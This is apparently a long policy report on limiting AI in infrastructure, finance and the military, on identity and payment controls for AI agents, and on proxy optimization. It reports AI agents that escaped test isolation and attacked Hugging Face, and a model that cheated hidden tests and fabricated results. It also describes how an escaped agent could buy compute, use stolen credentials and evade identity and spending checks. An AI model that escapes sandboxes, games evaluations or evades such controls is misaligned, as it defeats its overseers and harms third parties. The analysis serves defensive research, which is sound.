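The European Union has the most detailed general law on AI in infrastructure, but its main duties do not yet apply. The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers of these systems will have to assess risks, keep technical records and design each system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to override or stop the system, and must know that people tend to trust automated advice too much. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for these uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as lifts.

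The act regulates how companies deploy AI in these places but does not keep it out. Its coverage also depends on what counts as a "safety component". The Commission could argue that the imaginary scheduling agent is one because its failure could endanger people. The grid company could answer that the agent only reduces fuel costs and that separate equipment protects the grid. If the company won, it would avoid the strictest duties even though the agent could still contribute to a blackout. The act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

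Engineers have more specific guidance on industrial control systems, the computers that open valves and switch circuits. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to decide first whether they need AI at all, to keep people responsible for decisions and to build in safe fallbacks for when the AI fails. This advice fits Apollo's procedure well, especially the question of whether a task requires an affordance. The guidance is voluntary, so an operator under pressure to cut costs can ignore it.

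### Financial systems

Finance has automated rapidly for decades and has the most practical experience of limiting machines that act alone. Under the US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, brokers must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits before the orders reach an exchange. Exchanges also normally halt all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Separate limits pause trading in individual shares whose prices move too fast.

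#### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software responsible used no AI. According to the SEC's October 2013 order, a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. On the eighth, the new type of order activated a program that the company had stopped using years before. The program kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' requests.

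Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

Knight's staff had chances to stop the fault. Before trading opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program there as well. Human monitoring of an automated system is of little use if people need several minutes to understand a fault that costs about $10 million a minute.

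A position limit enforced by software would have reduced Knight's loss, whereas a market-wide halt would not have helped because the market as a whole barely moved. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these shares, but had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute to about $6.65 billion, and at that rate would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight lost roughly 7% of the positions' value. With the same percentage loss, a working $2 million limit would have kept the loss to about $140,000, and even a $100 million limit would have kept it to about $7 million. These are rough estimates, since the positions did not grow at a steady rate and a few more orders might have gone through after the limit was reached.

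The market access rule had been in force for about a year, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. A great advantage of this kind of limit against misaligned AI is that it works even if nobody knows why a system is behaving badly. But it only works if the system can't change it, and a capable system could get around it by spreading its orders across many brokers so that each saw only a harmless share.

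That problem falls to bodies that monitor the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that many firms might come to rely on the same few AI suppliers, and that similar models could lead them to trade in the same way at the same time. Its October 2025 report covered how authorities could monitor AI use in finance. This work may help regulators notice when reliance on a few suppliers becomes dangerous, but it does not limit that reliance.

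### Break-ins, advice and rivals

AISI's network tests suggest that a capable AI system may take access that nobody gave it, so where the stakes are high enough, the barrier needs to be partly physical. Some operators use a one-way link that sends readings out of a control network but carries no commands in. To get in, an AI system would then need help from someone inside or would have to tamper with equipment before it was delivered.

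Withholding access helps even when the barrier is imperfect. A system with permission to move money can steal during normal work, and each payment will look like part of its job. If it has no such permission, any payment it makes is a sign that something is wrong, so an automatic alarm can flag it without investigators having to interpret it.

Advice is harder to deal with. A commander who makes every decision personally may still choose from a list that an AI system wrote. If the list contains three ways to strike but leaves out waiting, the system has influenced the outcome without access to any weapon. Staff could reduce this influence by writing down their own options before reading the AI's, or by consulting a model from another developer. Both take time, and two models with similar training may leave out the same option. Advice is how a misaligned system would most easily influence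 a war while people kept formal command, but the US directive and the nuclear statements say little about it.

A government may also hesitate to restrict its military's use of AI if rivals do not restrict theirs. According to NDTV, the revised US targeting doctrine warns that adversaries' advances may force the US to adopt "completely autonomous systems". On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports estimates that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which helps to explain the Pentagon's urgency.

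Speed is a much stronger reason to automate some weapons than others. A ship under attack by 50 drones may sink if a person has to approve each shot, but a country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike gains little by using AI to decide on retaliation a few minutes sooner. Restrictions are therefore most likely to last where speed brings the least advantage, including on decisions about nuclear retaliation, which could kill the most people.

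### What restriction achieves in each scenario

In a **sudden takeover**, these restrictions would force an AI to break into weapons or infrastructure before it could use them against people. This could stop a moderately capable AI, or expose it early enough for people to respond. A vastly superior AI would probably find a way in, so the restrictions might only delay it. Handing over military command would still be a serious mistake, because even a mediocre AI could then skip one of the hardest stages of a takeover, overcoming armed opposition.

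In a **gradual loss of control**, restrictions can reserve certain decisions for people without anyone having to detect a plot. But those decisions are a small part of what people could lose. A country could keep every missile and power station under human control while AI systems took over its hiring, news and lawmaking. The restrictions also become less effective if human approval becomes routine.

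An **AI-run organization** could obey most of these rules without returning any power to people. An automated bank, for example, could keep every trade within its limits while no human understood its strategy. Requiring that a competent person be able to stop the system would help more, because the organization would have to employ such people and give them real authority. Position limits would also cap the damage the bank could do in a day.

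Restriction is probably most dependable against **correlated failure**, in which many systems go wrong together because they share a flaw. Suppose 20 grid companies use the same scheduling model, and it has a fault that appears on one day in 1,000. All 20 grids would fail together about once every three years, and none could send electricity to its neighbours. If regulators allowed only five companies to use that model, and the others used unrelated methods, the fault would affect five grids and the other 15 could still supply them. Regulators would not need to know whether the cause was misalignment or a programming error, but they would need to check that the other 15 companies had not bought the same model under a different name.

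## Identity, registration and financial controls on AI agents

A regulator that wants no more than five grid companies to rely on the same model needs to know which model each company's agent runs on. The name an agent gives is poor evidence, since anyone can write a name into a request. Reliable identification would help the regulator, and it might also obstruct an agent that had escaped its developer, because the agent would have to deal with banks, cloud companies and websites that could ask who is responsible for it.

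### What an escaped agent would have to pay for

An agent running outside its developer's data centre would need somebody else's computers, money to rent them and accounts to do business through. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a hypothetical agent that expects its developer to modify it or switch it off. The agent requests extra computing time for reasons that look legitimate, then uses compromised credentials to copy itself to an outside cloud service. It then pays for more computers from cryptocurrency accounts funded by rewards for reporting software flaws.

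How much server capacity an agent would have to rent depends on its size. If a model takes up 5 terabytes, and each server holds 640 gigabytes and rents for $20 an hour (all invented figures), one copy would need eight linked servers, at about $3,800 a day or $115,000 a month. A model small enough for one server would cost $480 a day. The larger agent needs a steady income and is a more noticeable customer. Both have to keep paying, so a cloud company that fails to spot the agent when it opens an account has another chance to do so at each payment.

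Cryptocurrency would let an agent hold money without a bank. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that being able to acquire cryptocurrency is virtually the same as being able to acquire resources in general, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. An agent could also take over other people's machines without paying, a possibility that *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) investigates. Checks on paying customers would not prevent this.

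### How well models do at acquiring resources

AISI tests these abilities with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tasks include passing a financial service's know-your-customer checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20, which cover four stages:

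| Stage | How the best models did in the third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Obtaining the model's own weights | No separate result in the summary |
| Obtaining computing power and money | Strongest here |
| Copying the model onto the new machines | Struggled |
| Keeping access to those machines | Struggled |

The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on AISI's tasks. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The models did best at the stages that customer checks and payment controls are meant to guard. This is a reason to strengthen them, but only weak evidence that a model could beat real checks, because the tasks were simplified.

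An agent would also have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. With 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 94%. If an alarm stopped the agent after its first failed attempt, that chance would stay at about 13%, so detecting failed attempts could matter as much as making each stage harder.

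AISI judged that models at the time were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could do so, or that it would try to without being told. These results are more than a year old and predate the models that completed AISI's simulated company networks in 2026. Those models may be much better at the later stages, where the 2025 models struggled.

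### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a small surveying firm has an AI agent that turns aerial photographs into maps, and the agent tries to buy $300 of computing time. The firm allows it to spend up to $400 on one purchase and $1,000 in a day.

**The agent presents an identifier.** *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running copy for one user. Two instances of the same model can behave differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The identifier can come with information such as safety test results, past incidents and which agent created the instance.

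The cloud company must check that nobody altered the identifier in transit, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. An encrypted connection protects against tampering, and a digital signature protects against forgery. The third check is harder because a thief can present a genuine identifier. The surveyors' software may also label the agent "agent 7", which would not identify it elsewhere. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) therefore distinguishes local identifiers from global ones that work anywhere on the internet.

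**The company checks who is responsible for the agent.** An agent is not a legal person, so the company needs to link it to someone who is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) calls this *identity binding* and compares it to a number plate, which links a car to a driver through a registry. The company also needs to know that the surveyors allowed the agent to buy computing time. Under *authenticated delegation*, the surveyors sign a digital statement of what the agent may do for them, and the company verifies the signature. If the agent hires a second agent, it can pass on some or all of its authority but cannot add to it.

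The $300 purchase is under the agent's limit for a single payment, but the agent also has a daily limit. Suppose it has $300 left for the day and ten of its copies each try to spend $300 at the same moment. If the payment service checks all ten requests before recording any of them, it will approve $3,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that avoids this by reserving the money before issuing permission to pay. Each permission works only once, so nobody can copy it and pay again.

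**The service logs the action.** A useful record identifies the agent, the person it acted for, what it bought and the authority it relied on. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests linking each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer (the company that runs the system for users). The seller and the payment service should keep their own copies of the record where the agent cannot edit them.

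**Somebody can revoke the credential.** If the surveyors see a charge they don't recognize, they can cancel the agent's authority, and the next seller will refuse the agent. But several departments or firms may share one agent, and one may want to withdraw while the others keep using it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a research review, describes a design called VERA that cancels a single link in the chain of authority, so a shared agent remains available as long as another independent link authorizes it.

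Like the position limits in share trading, these controls cap the damage whatever its cause. If n copies each have a daily limit L, and it takes t days for someone to notice and revoke their credentials, the most they can spend is

maximum loss = n × L × t

An agent with a $1,000 daily spending limit can cost the surveyors up to $3,000 in three days. If it makes 500 copies of itself and each gets its own limit, the maximum loss rises to $1.5 million. A single limit shared by all the surveyors' agents would keep the maximum at $3,000, so the limit should apply to the responsible person or firm as well as to each agent.

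### Registers, proof of personhood and customer checks

The proposals differ in what they would tell a seller, and each leaves an escaped agent some way around it.

| Proposal | What the seller learns | What an escaped agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which running copy it is dealing with | Use a stolen identifier |
| Authenticated delegation | Whom the agent acts for, and within what limits | Act under stolen authority |
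| Personhood credential | That a real person is responsible, without a name | Pay or persuade someone to lend theirs |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Who is renting the machines | Rent through a front man |
| Register of agents | The owner of each listed agent | Stay off the register |

A *personhood credential* proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who. It does not identify an AI system. It would mainly help against one person, or one agent, posing as thousands of customers. Chan, Wei and colleagues mention a fraudster who used many fake accounts to play AI-generated music on Spotify and collected millions of dollars. If each account had required a different person's credential, he would have needed to recruit an accomplice for each one.

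Cloud companies were the bottleneck in the earlier example of the two laws, so they are an attractive place for checks. At a minimum, they could verify who is paying. They could also run only agents that had passed certain safety tests, but Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that this may achieve little if many customers modify agents and run them themselves. A customer can rent a server for weather forecasts and then load a different program onto it, so if a company does not inspect what its customers run, the number of linked servers and the length of the rental may be better warning signs than the stated purpose.

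A public register would list agents and their owners before anything went wrong, but somebody competent would need to check the entries. Chan, Wei and colleagues describe a certification company, TRUSTe, that claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often didn't. A 2009 study found that the sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A register that accepted owners' entries unchecked could similarly make a dangerous agent look approved.

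*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes an alternative to universal registration. The affected party puts a distinctive marker into content the agent will read, and the company that supplies the agent's model searches its records for that marker to find the responsible account. In tests, simple text markers were almost always detectable when nobody tried to remove them. For hostile users, the paper proposes markers that depend on meaning, which survive rewording and cannot be filtered out without making the agent worse at its task. The method does not work when someone runs an openly published model on their own machines, because the supplier has no records to search.

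### Payment protocols and law in late 2026

Companies that profit from online sales have begun to build some of these controls. *Provable Authority*, published in October 2026, describes three protocols for agents' purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the order, and returns a receipt. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardizes how an agent checks out. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant verify the agent it is dealing with.

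These protocols mostly serve honest customers and merchants who want to avoid disputes. If the surveyors' agent orders the wrong product, a signed mandate helps settle whether the mistake was theirs or the agent's. An escaped agent with a stolen card could avoid the protocols by shopping as an ordinary customer, as long as merchants still accept payments made without them.

Other designs address weaknesses in the payment step or the checks around it. One addition to Google's protocol makes each mandate valid only once and only in its original context. *Provable Authority* would require a company to list its AI purchasing agents and human purchasing clerks, with their limits, in the same record of who may act for it. Bounded Agents, a system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, tracks an agent's actions and blocks harmful combinations of them. For example, an agent might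 be allowed to read customer files or email outsiders, but not both in one session.

The law already covers parts of this chain. Know-your-customer checks usually make it possible to trace a payment from a bank account to whoever opened it. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out that people may still not know which system it is, and an investigator may not know who deployed it. For example, a pharmacist who knows only that an AI placed an order cannot tell whether the order came from a hospital or a stranger.

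### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and published an account the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked.

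OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents were in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorized channels and reached outside systems. OpenAI used the main model involved only for internal research. METR, which reviewed the incident with Redwood Research, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

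With a reliable identifier on the agents' traffic, Hugging Face could have known whom to contact on the first day, nine days before OpenAI linked the activity to its agents. But deployers attach identifiers to traffic they know about, and these agents had left the channels OpenAI intended them to use. If Hugging Face had refused all unidentified traffic, it would also have blocked people and ordinary software. An identifier would therefore have helped only if the agents had kept using it while breaking other rules.

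Tracing through the supplier looks more promising in this case, because OpenAI could have searched its own records. Hugging Face would have needed to place a marker where the agents would read it, then ask OpenAI and other developers to search for it. OpenAI's search would have had to include its internal research models, which a search of paying customers' accounts would miss. At best, this might have saved several days, but the attack lasted only three days and could have ended before anyone finished searching.

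Identifiers might have been more useful to OpenAI than to Hugging Face. If each agent's identifier had linked it to the test that launched it, staff who caught one agent could have found and stopped the others. Spending limits and customer checks would have made little difference, because the agents ran in OpenAI's own tests and did not have to rent computers.

The most important failure came before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Hugging Face revoked credentials before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so the response did not have to wait until the attacker was identified.

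METR and Redwood cannot independently determine how OpenAI traced the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period ends three days before Hugging Face's disclosure and a week before OpenAI identified its agents.

### Ways around the checks

Stolen credentials are probably the hardest problem for any system of identifiers. A valid credential proves that somebody once granted authority to an agent, but a different agent may be using it. Giving credentials short lifetimes and low limits reduces what a thief gains from each one, but does not help much if the thief can keep stealing more. An AI system as good at breaking into networks as the best current models might be able to do that.

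A person can get an AI agent past identity checks by opening an account in his own name, with his own passport, and letting the agent use it. He might do this for pay or because the agent has deceived him. Because the checks record his identity, investigators can still question him, which may deter people from knowingly helping an agent.

An accurate identifier can also lead to someone who has no control over the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *rogue replication*, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. The owner may believe they shut the agent down long ago, while copies keep acting in ways that investigators can trace to the owner. The paper places this problem at the edge of what deployment rules can address. Credentials that expire unless a person renews them would cut off some forgotten agents, but only if the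 copies could not renew their own.

An AI agent can use cryptocurrency to avoid banks, but it still has to spend the money somewhere. If cloud companies identify every customer, they can accept cryptocurrency and still know who is renting their machines. This works only where companies carry out the checks. One company that skips them can undo the effect of a law if the agent knows which company to choose. Some countries might let their cloud companies ignore the rules to win business. These countries would be most useful to agents that need little computing power, because a small cloud company abroad might have one spare server but not hundreds.

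The simplest way for an agent to avoid identification is to present no identifier. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend that services still admit agents without identifiers but limit how quickly they can act, at least while identifiers are experimental. Chan, Wei and colleagues also suggest separate *agent channels*, which would offer identified agents a faster and more reliable connection than the website that people use. This would give honest agents a reason to identify themselves, and a service could close the agent channel in an emergency without shutting out its human customers. The incentive weakens as agents get better at using ordinary websites, where tests to tell people from machines are unreliable.

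A spending limit on unidentified customers is more useful when combined with personhood credentials. Suppose cloud companies let each unidentified customer spend $50 a day. The large agent in the earlier example needs about $3,800 a day, so it would have to open 77 accounts, which is easy if it can invent 77 customers. If each account required a different person's credential, and cloud companies could detect reused credentials, the large agent would have to recruit or deceive 77 people, any of whom might report it, while the small agent would need only ten.

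### What banking controls achieve against criminals

Banks have checked their customers for decades, and criminals still launder very large sums. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably around 0.2%. The estimate is old, and it is rough because nobody can count the money that launderers keep hidden. But it is a strong argument against expecting bank checks alone to prevent a capable AI agent from getting funds.

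The figure does not count people who never tried to launder money because they expected the bank to catch them, or the fees that launderers pay for help in evading the controls. An agent might also be more vulnerable to the controls than a drug trafficker, who can leave money hidden for years, because the agent has to keep paying for the computers it runs on.

This makes repeated checks more valuable than the seizure rate suggests. Suppose each payment has a 0.2% chance of exposing the agent, and exposure ends its activity. This example is hypothetical, since the UN figure is a share of money, not of payments. The agent would have a 94% chance of making 30 payments safely but about a 14% chance of making 1,000. It could improve its odds by paying for several months at once, although a large payment might attract more attention. If a frozen account only forces the agent to open another one,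 exposure becomes a recurring setback and the agent carries on.

Checks by banks are therefore most useful as support for checks on computing power, which a large agent has fewer ways to avoid. Neither kind of check offers much protection against a small agent or one that can steal machines.

### The cost to privacy

Identifiers could reveal a lot about the people who use agents. Someone's agent might book medical appointments, search for a divorce lawyer and donate to a political party, and a common identifier would let anyone with the records connect all three. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and reduce the expression of new ideas. Attackers could also use leaked records to find agents that handle valuable accounts, then plant misleading instructions on the websites those agents visit.

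The usual reply is that a seller rarely needs to know a customer's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name, confirm only that a real person is responsible for the agent, and reveal the name if the agent caused harm. Internet providers already do something similar when they give customers' details to criminal investigators. A service could also ask only for the information it needs, such as whether the agent may spend $300. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think identifiers are most justified when an agent could have a large effect, such as by moving money or contacting real people, so a search for train times would not need one.

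These replies reduce the loss of privacy but require a lot of trust in the intermediary. A company that holds millions of names is a tempting target for thieves, including AI agents looking for credentials to steal. A company that has lawfully learned a customer's name may also pass it on. Chan, Wei and colleagues leave open who should be able to request the names and on what conditions. A whistleblower whose agent sends documents to a newspaper would need to know whether the police could get the whistleblower's name without a court order.

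## Gradual loss of control through agents that optimize proxies

An AI agent can carry a valid identifier, stay within its spending limit and follow its owner's instructions, and still do harm because the owner asked for the wrong thing. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers may tell its agent to raise satisfaction scores, and the agent may do so by surveying only customers who have just received a refund. Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes what could happen if much of society ran on instructions like this one.

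### How the scenario unfolds

Trial and error works better for goals with quick, measurable results. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work. Trial and error is of little use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goals, since it can search a huge number of strategies but needs a measurable result to choose between them. In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he adds that organizations with measurable goals will be more successful and so control a growing share of resources.

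People will therefore give AI systems proxies for what they care about. At first, a company's profit is a fair sign of how much it benefits its customers, and a fall in complaints to the police suggests that the streets are safer. But AI systems keep looking for ways to improve these numbers, and some of the most effective involve deception. In Christiano's account, companies end up manipulating customers and capturing their regulators, while police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints.

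People repair the proxies and ban the worst abuses until the work becomes too complex for them. Christiano points out in a later talk that people are also likely to automate the work of learning about a field and applying AI to it. AI systems would then design the repairs, and people would need some sign that the repairs were working, such as fewer scandals. That sign is another proxy, and a system could improve it by keeping scandals out of the news.

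There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People really get richer for a while, and a country that restricts its AI systems falls behind the others. In an interview with Filan, Christiano compares humanity to a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

### Why the highest score misleads

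The option with the highest score can disappoint even if nobody cheats. Suppose a city compares 100 plans for police patrols, and each plan's score is its true value plus an error. The true values and errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores include errors as well as true values, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the winning score is about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 above average. Half the variance in the scores comes from error, so on average half of the winning plan's lead is luck, and its true value is only about 1.8 above average.

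| Plans compared | Winner's score above average | Winner's true value above average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

In this case, comparing more plans still finds better ones, but the gap between score and true value also grows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect regressional Goodhart, a form of Goodhart's law. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

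The result can be much worse if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the scores are exactly right for 999 plans in 1,000, but a flaw in the scoring adds 20 points to the remaining one. If the city compares 100 plans, there is a 90% chance that the flaw affects none of them, and the city then picks the best plan, which is about 2.5 points better than average. If it compares 10,000, the flaw will affect about ten, and the city will pick the best of those ten, which is only about 1.5 points better than average. Comparing more plans will therefore probably leave the city with a worse one.

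If the amounts the flaws added to the scores also varied widely, the city would pick the plan with the biggest flaw, which would on average be no better than a plan chosen at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. When the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavy tails, the expected true value of high-scoring options falls back to the average as the required score rises.

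*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that optimizing a proxy can also become harmful. If the proxy's errors have heavier tails than the true values, then among the top-scoring options a higher score can go with a lower true value. The harm can be greater if the worst options have the largest errors. This pattern is plausible where fraud is possible, since a company without a working product has the most reason to invent its results.

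To check whether real scores have such errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found that the scores looked light-tailed. The proofs therefore describe a possible failure and do not show that today's training methods already suffer from it.

A separate problem arises when a proxy leaves out something people value. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model in which limited resources force people to choose between several good things. In one example, people value happiness and beauty equally but can measure only happiness. They start with 3 units of each, a total of 6. Maximizing happiness alone gives them about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so they are worse off even though their measure has improved.

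Neth notes that the damage depends on how low the unmeasured good can fall. Legal minimum standards might therefore limit the damage. If a law required at least 2 units of beauty in his example, people could still reach 4 units of happiness, and the total would stay at 6. But somebody would have to measure beauty well enough to enforce the minimum.

### Gaming in AI tests and in police work

AI agents already exploit flaws in the way people score them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that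 described the expected answer.

METR estimates the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is its usual rule, and at over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same software, though it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges that the model also fabricated research results. METR later reviewed the attack on Hugging Face and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how their test was scored.

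METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such open misbehaviour. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. The rate of detected cheating is a proxy for honesty, so a developer that trained its models to lower the rate might teach them to hide cheating rather than stop. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

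A software test usually has no customer who would notice a fake result, so METR's findings don't tell us how often agents would get away with cheating in a company. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes a case from a public service, though it involves human police officers. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and the results affect officers' pay and promotion. According to Clarke, the system at first made cities much safer, but officers later kept crimes out of the statistics and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to raise their activity figures.

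In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that crime was down only about 40%. If both figures were correct and used the same starting point, two-thirds of the remaining crime was missing from the statistics. The figures are rough because Clarke's source is a podcast, but they suggest that optimizing a proxy can bring a large real improvement while the proxy greatly exaggerates it.

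People eventually exposed the manipulation. Clarke worries that AI systems would be harder to catch because their decisions are hard to understand. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that an AI system is easier to inspect than a human brain, but that a single system that replaced an institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution.

Evidence from companies is more disputed. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who claims that social media algorithms make people's views more extreme because people with extreme views click more predictably. In his debate with Ngo, Christiano doubts that Facebook's news feed steers society in any meaningful sense, since nobody designed it to choose posts for their long-term effect on politics.

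### Measures against bad proxies

In an invented example, a city pays a company to run its police records and plan its patrols with AI agents, and the company earns a bonus when recorded burglaries fall. In the first year, actual burglaries fall 5%, from 10,000 to 9,500, but recorded burglaries fall 40%, from 6,000 to 3,600. The recorded number falls more because the agents have made the online report form much longer and filed some break-ins as lost property.

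Several independent measures would reveal the difference. The city could survey random households about burglaries, including those they never reported. It could also check insurance claims, but these may miss the same burglaries as the police figures if insurers require a police report. Dung and Mai raise the same problem about AI safety techniques that fail together.

Independent measures would help the city choose among patrol plans. If it scored each of the 100 plans by the average of four measures with independent errors, the winner would be about 2.2 better than average, instead of 1.8 with one measure. To guard against the 20-point flaw, the city could score each plan by the median of three measures. If each measure had its own flaw, which one plan in 1,000 exploited, a plan would have to exploit two flaws to benefit. The chance that any of 10,000 plans did so would be about 3%, compared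 with near certainty for one measure. These figures are optimistic, because an agent that deliberately looked for flaws would do better than chance.

**Audits of outcomes** check what happened to particular people. An auditor could phone 50 random callers and ask what they had reported. If the agents had misfiled a tenth of the calls, the auditor would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one misfiled call. The sample would have to come from the original call log, because the agents control the later records. The audit would still miss victims who gave up on the form and never called.

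Researchers disagree about how long audits would keep working. In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Ngo separates feedback that is quick enough to use in training from slower checks after deployment, and argues that an agent that has never trained on the slower checks will not have learned to game them. Christiano expects developers to select systems that do well on those checks, and thinks they could collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans to train on. If Christiano is right, the city should keep changing its audit questions and withhold the detailed results so that the company cannot train on them.

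**Delayed or reversible rewards** give people time to discover manipulation. Suppose manipulating the record would earn the company $1 million, honest work would earn it $500,000, and a survey two years later had a 60% chance of exposing manipulation. If the city withheld the bonus until after the survey, manipulation would earn only $400,000 on average, so honest work would pay better. This gives the company a reason to change its agents' instructions, but does not directly affect the agents, which do not receive the money. It also might not influence a manager who plans to leave within a year.

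Capping rewards would also help, because, as Kwa and colleagues note, a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic effect of heavy-tailed errors. In the example with flaws of widely varying size, suppose the city counted every score above 3 as 3 and chose at random among the plans that reached it. On average, the chosen plan would be about 1.9 better than the average plan, instead of no better, because a bigger flaw would no longer bring a bigger advantage.

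**Liability for unmeasured harm** covers harms that the contract doesn't mention. Suppose a family reports a break-in, the agents file it as lost property, and the burglar returns a week later. A court could hold the company responsible for the second burglary even if the city had no rule about how to file reports. But the family would first have to find out what happened to its report, and few people would sue over a stolen bicycle. The company would face a greater threat if a regulator could claim damages for thousands of victims at once.

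Complaint channels can reveal harms that neither the city nor the auditor thought to look for, as long as nobody benefits from a low number of complaints. Clarke imagines an AI police service that must minimize complaints by the end of each day and offers better protection to people who don't complain. An independent office should therefore receive complaints directly. It could also submit test complaints through the company's website to check whether they arrive.

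**Limits on automating the evaluator** address the last step of Christiano's scenario, in which the repair process comes to follow a proxy. The city could let AI count survey answers but require people outside the company to choose the questions, conduct some of the interviews and decide whether the contract has succeeded. These people could keep up with the number of decisions by reviewing a random sample, as long as they can still understand each case. A sample of 1,000 cases gives a margin of error of about three percentage points whether the agents handle 100,000 cases or 100 million, but it may miss rare disasters.

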